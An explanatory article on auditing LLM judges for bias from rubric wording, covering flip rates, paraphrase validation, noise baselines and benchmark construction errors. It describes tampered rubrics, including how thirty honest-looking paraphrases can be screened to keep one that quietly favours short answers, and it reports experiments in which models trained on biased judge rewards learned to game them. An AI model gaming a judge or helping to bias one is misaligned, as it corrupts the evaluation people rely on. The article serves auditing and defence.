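# Auditing LLM judges for bias caused by rubric wording: rephrasing, reordering and swapping the instructions and measuring how verdicts move

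## What a wording audit tests

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output according to written instructions. It returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. Judges have spread quickly because human graders are slow and expensive, and because helpfulness, safety and most other qualities people want in a response have no answer key that a program could check. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes samples and an evaluation context and returns an evaluation. The judge scores a single sample, compares two, or ranks three or more.

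Most LLM judges work from a rubric, the part of the instructions that states the criteria and what each score means. The term comes from educational measurement, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). A rubric makes the grounds for a grade explicit, but its author could have worded the same criteria in many other ways. A wording audit measures how much the judge's verdicts depend on the wording the author chose.

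### A small example

Suppose a company runs a support assistant, and a user asks it how to reset a home router. The company's judge prompt, the full instructions given to the judge, contains this rubric: "Prefer the response that solves the user's problem. If both solve it, prefer the one that is more useful to a person without technical knowledge." The first response tells the user, in one line, to hold the button on the back for ten seconds and wait for the lights. The second adds a warning that the reset wipes the Wi-Fi password and a note on where to find the default one. The judge's verdict, meaning the response it picks, is the longer one.

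Suppose someone extends the last sentence to read "... a person without technical knowledge, who will usually want to get straight to the fix." The edit reads like a clarification, but it may well push the judge towards the one-line answer, here and on thousands of other questions, though the criteria don't mention brevity. If the editor intended this, the result is a tampered rubric, meaning one deliberately edited to push verdicts in a direction its stated criteria do not call for. The effect on the verdicts is the same if the editor only wanted to be helpful.

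A judge's verdict can change for reasons other than the rubric. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a software workbench for auditing judges, divides a judge into the model with its sampling settings, the prompt, the rubric, the code that turns the model's raw reply into a verdict, and the set of verdicts the judge may return. A wording audit changes only the prompt and the rubric and keeps everything else fixed, including the responses being judged.

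### Where the verdicts go

A safety benchmark typically sends harmful requests to a model and reports the share of replies that a judge labels harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, twelve prompts that shared the same definition of harm, and ran all twelve over the same replies from six models to the 400 requests in a public test set, HarmBench. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The order of the models also changed in places. With one prompt GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4-6 (7.9% harmful replies against 5.8%), and with another it looked safer (15.0% against 16.8%). The safest and least safe models kept their places throughout, so the changes in order were between models of similar quality.

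Other judges monitor software agents. The judge receives a record of what the agent did and a written safety policy, which serves as the rubric, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". A bias here changes which actions the judge flags.

Judge verdicts have their widest effect when they are used for training. A preference label is a verdict, kept as training data, that one response is better than another. Early methods for training chat models on human feedback got these labels from people, while training on AI feedback gets them from a judge. The training algorithm takes each labelled pair and raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one. In a related method, the judge's score is used directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce responses that score highly. The rubric affects the training in both cases because it determines which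 responses the judge favours. If fifty thousand labels come from a judge using the edited router rubric, the model trained on them is repeatedly pushed to leave out the warning about the password.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that last step under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Nobody can observe a real judge's bias, so they added a known one. A clean judge scored each response, and a second judge added half a point whenever the response showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined reward, with four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and the combined reward kept rising while the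 clean score stalled or fell. The model started at 42.8 on the HealthBench medical benchmark. Training on medical questions raised its score to 47.4 without a bonus and lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

A rubric edit would rarely produce so crude a bias, and in the two remaining runs the model never found the feature, probably because it rarely wrote anything like it before training. Still, the experiment shows that a biased judge can produce a biased model. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary conditions. It injected no bias and varied only the judge model, keeping the rubrics and training recipe the same. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. They also differed in how often their responses hit a 4,000-character cap, which was 97% of the time for the model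 trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge and 16.3% for the one trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 4.2% before training.

Neither experiment varied the wording of a rubric. Both examined how biased verdicts lead to a biased model, while a wording audit measures the earlier step, how a change in wording biases the verdicts. Chen and colleagues cover both steps in their summary of work on deliberate attacks. They report that preference labels produced with a tampered rubric carry its bias into the trained model's parameters, where restoring the old rubric does not remove it, and that such edits can pass benchmark validation.

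### Changing the words and nothing else

A wording audit is a controlled experiment. The auditor runs the judge on a set of items with the original prompt, changes the wording, runs the same judge on the same items, and compares the verdicts item by item. An item is whatever the judge returns one verdict on, such as a question with two responses. The responses are identical in both runs, and so are the model and its settings if the auditor has pinned them, including the model version behind the provider's interface. Any difference in verdicts then comes from the wording or from the judge's run-to-run noise. To account for that noise, the auditor also runs the identical prompt twice (the repeat baseline).

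A side experiment in Zhang's study shows why pinning the judge model matters. Zhang distributed the twelve prompts across three judge models, and GLM-5 received only the third wording of each prompt type. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of replies harmful on average, against 7.9% for Sonnet. GLM-5 might be a stricter judge, but the wording could equally explain the gap, because the third wordings also produced the highest harmful rates for most of the models being judged in the main experiment, where Sonnet handled every prompt. Zhang calls the design partially confounded and bases the main conclusions on the single-judge runs.

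The method is older than LLM judges. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how the output should change, or stay the same, when they alter the input in a known way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software with a toolkit named CheckList. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the answer. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the tweet's sentiment, but it changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. Its directional tests make an edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a complaint should never make it more positive, but Google's service rated text more positive after 34.6% of such negative additions. Those systems are out of date, but today's judge audits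 use both types of test almost unchanged. Neither type needs labelled data, because each checks how two outputs relate, not whether either is right.

When applied to sentiment software, CheckList changes the text under analysis and keeps the task fixed, whereas a wording audit of a judge changes the statement of the task. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) stress in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, their study of judges for agent safety, that the text the auditor rewrites also defines the correct verdict. So before running the audit, the auditor has to decide whether and how each rewrite should change the verdict.

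That decision sorts the rewrites, or variants, into two kinds. A meaning-preserving variant calls for the same decision as the original, so verdicts should not change. For example, Weng and colleagues replace "must not" with "is prohibited from", and Hassell and colleagues reorder independent scoring criteria. A meaning-changing variant calls for a different decision, and verdicts should change in a direction the auditor can name in advance. If a safety policy that forbids "any violation" is changed to forbid only "clear and significant violations", some verdicts should change from unsafe to safe, and hardly any from safe to unsafe. The router rubric with its extra clause about getting straight to the fix falls between the two kinds, and much of the skill in auditing lies in handling such cases.

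### Flips and shifts

The simplest measurement is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs. It doesn't show which way the verdicts moved, but the signed shift does. To compute the signed shift, the auditor chooses a direction, counts the items that moved that way, subtracts those that moved the opposite way, and divides by the total number of items.

In this example, a judge chooses between a short and a long response to each of ten questions. The verdicts are invented, and an asterisk marks each one that differs from the verdict under the original prompt.

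| Item | Original prompt | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | short* | short* |
| 2 | long | long | short* |
| 3 | short | short | short |
| 4 | long | long | long |
| 5 | short | long* | short |
| 6 | long | short* | short* |
| 7 | short | short | short |
| 8 | long | long | short* |
| 9 | short | long* | short |
| 10 | long | long | long |
| **Flip rate** | | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
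| **Signed shift towards short** | | 0 | +4 of 10 |
| **Short response wins** | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The two rewordings have the same flip rate. Rewording A moved two verdicts to the short response and two to the long one, so the short response still wins four times in ten. Rewording B moved all four to the short response, which now wins eight times in ten. A is worse for someone who needs the right verdict on item 5, but only B distorts a benchmark that reports how often concise answers win. The difference is larger in training, because A's flips add label noise that slows learning without teaching a consistent preference about length, whereas B's flips all push the model toward short responses.

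If *a* of *n* items move in the named direction and *b* move against it, the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the signed shift is (*a* − *b*)/*n*. The shift can never exceed the flip rate, and equals it only when every flip goes the same way. With only two possible verdicts, the signed shift is also the change in the headline percentage, as the bottom row of the table shows. A published change in that percentage therefore gives a minimum flip rate. For example, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate moved by 24.2 points between two of Zhang's prompts, so at least about 24% of verdicts must have flipped. Zhang does not report this minimum, which follows from the formulas if one ignores the few replies that dropped out because the judge's output was malformed. The true flip rate could be a good deal higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the percentage.

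A change in the rubric's meaning can look like an extreme effect of rewording. When Weng and colleagues swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, the judge DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on 141 of 200 agent records. Every change was from unsafe to safe, so the flip rate and the signed shift were both 70.5%.

When verdicts are scores on a scale, an audit also has to define how large a change counts as a flip, because a move from 7 to 8 out of 10 may be too small. In their worked example, Hassell and colleagues did not count changes of up to one point on a ten-point scale. Even with that allowance, reordering the rubric's criteria flipped 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, compared with 4.0% when the same prompt was rerun. One item's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

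### Sensitive judge or tampered rubric

People run wording audits to answer two questions. The sensitivity question is how many of a judge's verdicts in normal use would have been different if its owners had worded the rubric a little differently. They can answer it at any time by writing several variants with the same meaning and computing flip rates. The tampering question is whether an edit has biased a particular rubric that has changed hands or been through a few rounds of editing.

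A large shift in verdicts on the sensitivity test doesn't prove that someone tampered with the rubric, because rewording with no intent to bias the judge can also move verdicts. Weng and colleagues had three annotators certify that their rewrites kept the meaning of a safety policy, but the rewrites still flipped up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts beyond what repeat runs produced. In three of the four smaller judges they tested, the rewrite with the largest effect moved the policy's exceptions into their own section at the front.

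Innocent edits can push verdicts in one direction, as rewording B did, so an auditor who sees only the verdicts could easily mistake such an edit for tampering. Zhang wrote three versions of each prompt type, meant to be equivalent. In prompts that asked the judge to assess a response claim by claim, DeepSeek V3 judged 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3% of responses harmful under the three versions. The third version described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", where the first had "senior AI safety evaluator". Sonnet was mostly stricter with the third versions across prompt types, for no obvious reason in the text. Weng and colleagues appended version numbers and review-committee notes to a policy, which flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, mostly from safe to unsafe.

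Deliberate bias can easily look accidental. Someone who wants shorter answers to win can write thirty honest paraphrases of the rubric, run the judge with each, and keep one that favors shorter answers. A careful reader would find nothing wrong with any sentence in it, and its effect on verdicts might be no larger than the shifts that arise by accident.

Judges differ in how much their verdicts move under harmless rewording. In the study by Weng and colleagues, the one frontier-scale model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no more flips under certified rewrites than under plain repetition. With a judge that steady, a one-sided shift after an edit would be much harder to attribute to chance phrasing, though the result comes from only 200 items and a single base policy. The smaller judges were less stable, and the sets of items that flipped barely overlapped between any two of them. An auditor therefore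 can't rely on another judge's figure for normal movement. To call a shift suspicious, they need to know how far this judge's verdicts move when people with no motive to bias the result reword this rubric.

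## Writing the variants and checking that they mean the same

The auditor needs variants that keep the meaning of the original judge prompt. If a variant asks for a different decision, a judge that follows it correctly will change its verdicts, and the audit will count that as instability. The auditor can rephrase the prompt, reorder its parts, or swap one element for another. Some of these edits keep the meaning by construction. The rest need a check, and no available check is conclusive.

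### Rephrasing

The router rubric from the small example above can take at least three kinds of rephrasing.

| Version | Rubric |
|---|---|
| Original | Prefer the response that solves the user's problem. If both solve it, prefer the one that is more useful to a person without technical knowledge. |
| Synonyms | Choose the response that fixes the user's problem. If both fix it, choose the one that is more helpful to someone without technical knowledge. |
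| Syntax | A response that solves the user's problem beats one that does not. Between two that both solve it, the one more useful to a person without technical knowledge wins. |
| Role framing | You are an experienced support engineer. Prefer the response that solves the user's problem. (The rest is unchanged.) |

All three rephrasings look equivalent, but each could change which response wins. "Helpful" can include friendliness, which "useful" mostly leaves out. A support engineer may misjudge what a beginner finds useful. Inspecting the edit alone can't rule out these effects, so every rephrasing needs a check.

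Published paraphrases vary in how closely they match in meaning. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 880 items, each given to the judge under two differently worded instructions. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." A reader is unlikely to answer those differently. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) has a looser pair, in which the first prompt asks "Is the response understandable?" and the second asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation can be understandable without being easy, so a judge that took the second question literally could reasonably answer "no" more often.

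Subasic and colleagues also sorted their paraphrases by the type of change, such as role framing, sentence structure or the way the prompt specifies the output. No type consistently produced higher agreement between judge models, which suggests that an auditor can't assume any one type of rewording is the least disruptive.

### Reordering

A rubric with several criteria can list them in any order, provided the criteria are independent.

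> **Before:** Score the reply from 1 to 5 on each point. Accuracy: the steps work. Caution: the reply warns about lost settings. Clarity: a beginner can follow it.
>
> **After:** Score the reply from 1 to 5 on each point. Clarity: a beginner can follow it. Accuracy: the steps work. Caution: the reply warns about lost settings.

Here the edit preserves the meaning because every criterion keeps its exact wording and none refers to another. The router rubric doesn't meet that condition because its second sentence is a tie-break that applies only when both responses solve the problem. Putting usefulness first would change the rubric's meaning. Phrases such as "the criterion above" cause the same problem.

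The order of the criteria affects a judge's scores even when the criteria are independent. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score short stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. In 58 of the 60 judge-criterion pairs, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. The largest gap between a criterion's best and worst position was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The judge writes its scores one after another, so earlier scores may shift later ones in the same direction.

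The auditor can also reorder the score levels, listing "5 = excellent" first instead of last while each number keeps its description. This too preserves meaning by construction. To separate bias toward a score from bias toward a position in the list, Xu and colleagues used the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of its reverse. Across these ten orderings, each score appears in each position exactly twice, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time, regardless of the quality of the texts. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Adding an instruction to ignore the order of the options barely changed these biases.

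GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias. Xu and colleagues used its scores to rank four candidate responses to each question twice, once with scores averaged over the ten orderings and once with scores from ten runs of the standard ordering. The top response still differed between the two rankings on 21% to 38% of questions, depending on the dataset. Across all six judges, the range was 15% to 41%. An auditor who reorders a rubric should therefore report the flip rate as well as the signed shift.

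Finally, when the judge chooses between two responses, the auditor swaps their order and maps the verdict back to the response it refers to. The criteria and responses stay the same, so the swap preserves the prompt's meaning unless the prompt gives the two positions different roles, such as "current system" and "proposed replacement".

### Swapping labels, anchors and examples

In a scored rubric, each number has an anchor, the text that states what the number means. The auditor can change the numbers, the anchors, or any worked examples.

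A rubric might say "5 = a beginner could follow every step. 1 = a beginner would be lost." Swapping the labels gives "1 = a beginner could follow every step. 5 = a beginner would be lost." Rewording the top anchor of the original instead gives "5 = no step needs explaining to a beginner. 1 = a beginner would be lost."

The label swap preserves meaning by construction if the auditor converts the scores back. On a five-point scale, the converted score is 6 minus the judge's score, so a 1 under the swapped rubric counts as a 5. The reworded anchor may not preserve meaning, because a reply could explain every step well enough for a beginner to follow and still contain steps that needed explaining. Replacing anchor text is a form of rephrasing and needs the same checks.

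Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran the label swap on seven judges and five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, the judge's scores agreed less often between the original and swapped rubrics than between two runs of the original, and in the other, the rates were equal. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, repeated its score on 97.7% of summary ratings when it reran the original rubric but matched it on only 80.8% after the swap. Kim and colleagues conclude that judges respond partly to the number itself, not only to its description.

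That result might instead come from a judge settling on the right description and then writing down the wrong number, since a scale on which 1 is best goes against habit. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a related edit, a question that reverses the meaning of "yes", as a test of comprehension and exclude it from their measure of sensitivity to wording. Whichever reading is right, an auditor should report label reversals separately from paraphrases. Owners rarely reverse a scale when they revise a rubric, so a judge's trouble with reversed labels is weak evidence of how it will handle ordinary editing.

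A milder label swap replaces the numerals 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals, as in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025). Each new label matches exactly one old one, so the rubric's stated meaning doesn't change, although a C may suggest school grades in a way that a 3 does not.

Judge prompts often include a reference answer that would earn full marks. Li and colleagues also tested references with lower scores, generating new answers for scores 1 to 4. This swap isn't guaranteed to preserve the rubric's meaning, because a reference worth 3 shows the judge the middle of the scale instead of the top. If the new reference doesn't deserve its score, the variant has changed the standard, and any shift in verdicts may be the correct response to it.

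### Declaring the expected effect in advance

MAWILE, the auditing workbench from Megagon Labs, has this sorting built in. An auditor can edit four surfaces: the judge prompt, the rubric, the input to the system under evaluation, and that system's output. Every edit comes from an operator, a small specification of the surface, when the edit applies, how to produce and validate it, and the effect it should have on the verdict. Operators are either invariant or directional, in the same sense as CheckList's tests.

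Hassell and colleagues provide 16 invariant operators, six of which edit the judge's instructions. Two of the six follow fixed rules, one moving the output-format instructions to the front and the other reordering independent criteria. In the other four, a language model changes the role, changes the reasoning style, paraphrases the prompt or paraphrases the rubric. The seven built-in directional operators edit only the input or the response, so an auditor who wants to test a change in the rubric's meaning has to write a custom operator.

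A validator, run as a separate model call, checks the variants that need a judgement about meaning. The workbench discards any that the validator rejects before the judge runs. The user can assign different models to write the variants, validate them and judge. Doing so makes a model less likely to approve its own mistakes. Hassell and colleagues concede that the validator can also be wrong or biased.

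Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the rubric. In the published walkthrough, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 items from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, on a ten-point scale. A planning model chose nine invariant and five directional operators. It left out the operator that shortens or lengthens responses because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score.

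Of the invariant operators, reordering the criteria caused the most flips. At the rates given in the previous section, about 40 of 250 items would flip after reordering, against 10 on repeats, if each item counts once. The figure is more persuasive because no model rewrote anything, so a sloppy paraphrase can't explain the flips. The only remaining assumption is that the criteria were independent. The item whose score collapsed after the reordering is unlikely to be a stray verdict, since both of its scores are averages over several calls. The workbench queues such items for a person to read.

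Hassell and colleagues offer a little reassurance about model-written variants. They repeated their tests with two models writing the variants, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, and the average flip rate under invariant edits differed by only half a percentage point. The rate at which judges noticed deliberate damage to a response differed by 7.5 points. The choice of model seems to matter less for harmless edits than for harmful ones, though the two models could share a habit that neither test would expose.

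### Checking that a paraphrase asks the same question

Subasic and colleagues did more than most to validate their paraphrases. Claude 3 Opus wrote four alternatives to each original judge prompt, and human reviewers checked whether each one kept the intended task. The average embedding similarity was 0.93 (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar lists). Word overlap, the share of two prompts' distinct words that appear in both, was only 0.38. Three language models rated the pairs 79% to 84% similar. Three annotators also rated whether the two prompts in each pair required the same evaluation task, giving an average score of 76 out of 100.

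A good paraphrase should have high similarity and low word overlap. Subasic and colleagues read the rating of 76 out of 100 as strong equivalence, but it also leaves room for doubt. The annotators agreed well with one another (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78), but that only means they saw the same shortfall from 100. The paper's discussion of earlier work calls equivalence "guaranteed by construction", while its limitations section accurately describes the evidence as similarity scores and human ratings, with no test of logical entailment.

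Paraphrases with closer embeddings did not produce steadier verdicts. The correlation between a pair's similarity and the judge's agreement across the pair was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Subasic and colleagues infer that judges react to surface features that carry no meaning. The data support that only in part, because almost all the pairs had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, and a measure that varies so little can't predict much. An auditor can use similarity scores to discard paraphrases that have drifted off the subject, but not to choose the safest of the rest. The scores are also unlikely to catch a small edit with large consequences, such as adding "clear and significant" before "violations" in a long safety policy, because the rest of the text, and so most of the embedding, stays the same.

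People can also test whether two prompts are equivalent by grading with them instead of rating the prompts themselves. Subasic and colleagues hired ten annotators to grade 650 data points under the paraphrased instructions. Agreement between the annotators was good but not perfect (0.80 on a chance-corrected scale). The paper also cites an earlier study in which agreement between annotators dropped from 0.81 to 0.72 after their guidelines were paraphrased, although they had confirmed that the task was the same. So people can judge two wordings equivalent and still apply them differently. An auditor who can afford it should have people grade a sample of items under both wordings, to compare how much the grades change for people and for the judge.

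Automatic filters are cheaper than manual checking. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes one for rephrased benchmark questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates, and two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, had to agree that each candidate asked the same question as the original. Each candidate also had to pass a two-way entailment test, in which another model checks that each text implies the other. The two directions catch different faults. "The reply contains no errors" implies "the reply contains no serious errors", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test would reject a rubric edit that added the word "serious". Entailment fits statements better than instructions, since an instruction such as "prefer the shorter reply" is neither true nor false. An auditor may therefore have to restate each criterion as a claim about a response before running the test.

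Any such filter is itself a judge and can be wrong. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests one, the small model Qwen 1.5 4B, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. This is good practice, though the test used ordinary sentence pairs rather than rubrics. One of the paper's example paraphrase pairs is "I cannot assist with that." and "Let's move on to another topic.", but a safety judge might reasonably treat the first as a refusal and the second as an evasion. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software that generates the tests and lets a reviewer accept, reject or edit them before they are given to the judge.

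Bellibatlu and colleagues chose checks that need no opinion about meaning. Their program reads the 20 instruction templates in the benchmark and confirms four properties of every pair:

- both templates ask for the same set of answers, such as yes or no
- an answer means the same thing in both, so that "yes" never stands for opposite conclusions (polarity)
- both use the vocabulary of their own task (construct)
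- the two are not near-copies of each other

A pair that fails any of the first three checks is broken, but even a pair that passes all four may differ in meaning, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the list of synonyms that the program accepts, so they are assuming that a given judge treats "accurate" and "factually correct" as the same. One wording may also set a higher standard than the other without changing the topic. The program measures reading difficulty and the position of the query, but it can't keep them equal within a pair. Reading difficulty differed by as much as 3.7 school grades, and one relevance template placed the query almost halfway through the text while its partner placed it near the start.

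Nobody outside the project scored the pairs for equivalence. Language models unanimously approved them, but the models had consulted the code that generated the pairs and the equivalence tests instead of judging the wordings as printed. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this check circular and don't rely on it. Instead, they print all the templates for readers to inspect. This is practical because the instructions are the same for every item, so the whole benchmark depends on just 40 pairs of short texts. Readers can check any wording audit this way, since thirty variants of a rubric take an afternoon to read, however many thousand items the judge will run them on.

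### How construction errors appear in the results

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after review, found more faults while rebuilding it for the second, and published an account of both sets of faults. Anyone building an audit can learn from these errors, because each one produced results that looked like a finding about judges.

In the first version, one template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so the right answer for an accurate response was "no". The other templates asked whether the text was correct, so the right answer was "yes". The scoring counted this difference as a flip. Suppose there are five templates, one of them inverted, and every possible pair gets an equal share of the items. Four of the ten pairs contain the inverted template, so any judge with consistent verdicts would appear to flip on 40% of items, however accurate it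 was. The fault was noticeable because including the inverted template produced nearly the same flip rate for every judge, and a rate that doesn't vary with the judge is probably a property of the test. The signed shift wouldn't have revealed the fault, because with equal numbers of true and false statements, the flips from yes to no cancel those from no to yes.

The second error made judges look better than they were. Whenever an item asked for a choice between two candidates, the correct one came first. A judge that always answered "A" would have been right every time and would never have changed its verdict under any rewording. This error showed up in the results as a consistency score of 1.000 for most judges. The rebuilt benchmark shows each pair in both orders, so an "always A" judge scores 50% on accuracy. Its consistency would still be perfect, so to catch it the auditor also has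 to check how often each judge gives each answer. In the new version, the typical judge chose A on about half the rows.

The rebuild introduced a third fault. It assigned template pairs to items in a fixed rotation, but the items alternated between correct and incorrect statements. With ten template pairs, for example, the odd-numbered pairs would receive only correct statements and the even-numbered pairs only incorrect ones, so the template pair would determine the answer. The fault also left two of the templates with a 75/25 split between the two answers. A judge that always answered yes would have scored 75% under a template with mostly correct statements and 25% under one with the opposite mix, which would look like a 50-point effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed this by balancing the assignment within each answer. An auditor who runs every variant on every item avoids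 the problem, because each wording is then tested on the same mix of answers.

The items where the judge picks the better response had two subtler faults. Some responses appeared in several pairs with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned consistently was marked wrong on nearly half the items. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cut items until the longer response won exactly half the time, so that judges couldn't score well just by picking the longer one. They chose which items to cut by the size of the human majority, and cut only from one of the two groups (longer response wins or shorter response wins), which left easy cases in one group and close calls in the other. A judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length.

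All these faults passed the checks in place at the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the faults in the rebuild by asking what score a rule that ignores meaning would get, and whether anything in the files predicted the answer. They now publish those scores. Always choosing the first candidate gets 50%, choosing the longer one gets 48% to 51%, and choosing the passage that shares more words with the query gets 54%, with an interval that includes chance.

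### Exact checks and text written by a model

In software testing, a test oracle is any quick, mechanical way to tell whether an output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) applies the idea to test material for judges. When an edit follows a fixed rule, the rule also provides the oracle, because a program can compare the two texts and check whether the edit took place. Only some of the edits discussed above can be checked this way.

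| Edit | Exact check |
|---|---|
| Reordered criteria or score levels | Split both rubrics into their parts, sort them, and confirm that the lists match |
| Swapped candidates | Swap them back and compare with the original |
| Reversed score labels | Reverse them again and compare with the original |
| Paraphrase, new role, reworded anchor, new example | None |

A program can't check a paraphrase by reversing it, because paraphrasing follows no fixed rule. If a model drops the last criterion of a rubric while rephrasing it, the text gets shorter, but a faithful paraphrase can be shorter too. Somebody therefore has to read the paraphrase to check that it means the same as the original.

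Ballı's study shows what can happen without such a check. Ballı tested how well three judges could tell a true answer from a false one in Turkish, and had DeepSeek write both answers. GLM-5.2 chose the true answer on 64% of the Turkish items, against 96% on an English benchmark. The gap first appeared in a sample of 50 items and remained at 500. When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM-5.2 got every item right, which seemed to show an interaction between the writer and the judge. Ballı developed a detailed explanation based on the models' training data.

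The cause was a setting that capped replies at five tokens (word fragments). That is enough for a judge that answers "A" or "B", but the cap also applied to DeepSeek when it wrote the answers. Gemini's replies went through different code without the cap. When Ballı read the raw text, none of DeepSeek's false answers were usable: 81% were the cut-off opening of a polite phrase, and another 12.2% were exact copies of the true answer. With the limit raised, GLM-5.2's score on a set of DeepSeek-written items rose from 61% to 100%. Replication, a larger sample and a controlled experiment had all strengthened the false result because they measured the judge without checking the items.

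Ballı then introduced a similar fault into a rule-based design. A script was supposed to replace the first number in each of 50 sentences, but it left 20 unchanged without reporting an error. A plain comparison of the original and edited texts found all 20 without any model calls.

Where no oracle exists, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw texts from each batch before computing any statistic, and reporting their typical length and the share that are copies or fragments. The number follows from the chance that *n* random texts include at least one faulty one, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* if a fraction *p* of the batch is faulty. With 30% faulty, 13 texts give a 99% chance, but with 10% faulty it takes 44. Sampling suits model-written responses, which may run to thousands, but the auditor should read every rubric variant, because each variant goes to the judge with every item and a faulty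 paraphrase spoils all of that variant's results.

The exact checks can also miss a change in meaning, because they confirm only that a program made the intended edit. If a script put the router rubric's tie-break before its main criterion, the sorted parts would still match, and the check would pass a rubric whose meaning had changed.

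## Separating the effect of wording from the judge's own noise

The auditor runs the judge on the variants and counts the verdicts that flip. Some would have flipped anyway, because a judge can return different verdicts on an identical prompt. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most probable next token, reduces these flips without removing them. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that, with judges of software code, an apparent improvement in a model may be only sampling noise in the judge.

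Weng and colleagues measured the noise in their safety judges by running the unchanged policy three times at temperature zero and counting how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted that rate from the flip rate under a rewritten policy. The table gives the results for the rewrites that their annotators certified as equivalent. The last two columns come from their paper, and the first is their sum.

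| Judge | Flips under rewording | Flips on repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Haiku flips about half as many verdicts as GPT-5.4-mini when the rubric is reworded. But nearly all of Haiku's flips come from the rewording, while most of GPT-5.4-mini's also occur when the wording stays the same.

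A judge's noise rate can change with the rubric and over time. When Weng and colleagues collected a fresh set of verdicts later, Haiku's flips on repeats had risen from 0.7% to 2.3% and Gemini's from 1.1% to 4.8%, possibly because the providers had updated the models. Under a second safety policy, on a smaller set of items, Haiku's repeat flips reached 7.6% and its excess over noise fell to 0.5%. GPT-5.4-mini's excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, which took it from the steadiest of the four smaller judges to the least steady. An auditor therefore needs to measure repeat flips with the rubric in use, on the same items and in the same session as the variants.

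### Four calls per item

Bellibatlu and colleagues send each item to the judge four times, twice under prompt A and twice under a reworded prompt B. They compute the share of items on which the verdicts under A and B match, then subtract the repeat baseline, which is the share on which two runs of the same prompt match, averaged over A and B. A negative result means that verdicts matched less often across wordings than across repeats of the same prompt.

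A short derivation shows what this difference estimates. Take one item and treat each call as an independent draw from the judge's possible answers. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the judge gives answer *k* under prompt A, and *q*ₖ the probability that it gives *k* under prompt B. Two calls agree when both give the same answer, so the probabilities of agreement are:

- A against B: Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ
- A against A: Σ *p*ₖ²
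- B against B: Σ *q*ₖ²

Subtracting the average of the two repeat terms from the first gives

Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ − ½(Σ *p*ₖ² + Σ *q*ₖ²) = −½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

because (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² expands to *p*ₖ² − 2*p*ₖ*q*ₖ + *q*ₖ². The measure is minus one half of the summed squared differences between the two answer distributions, averaged over items. It is zero when the rewording leaves the judge's probabilities alone, however noisy the judge is, and negative otherwise.

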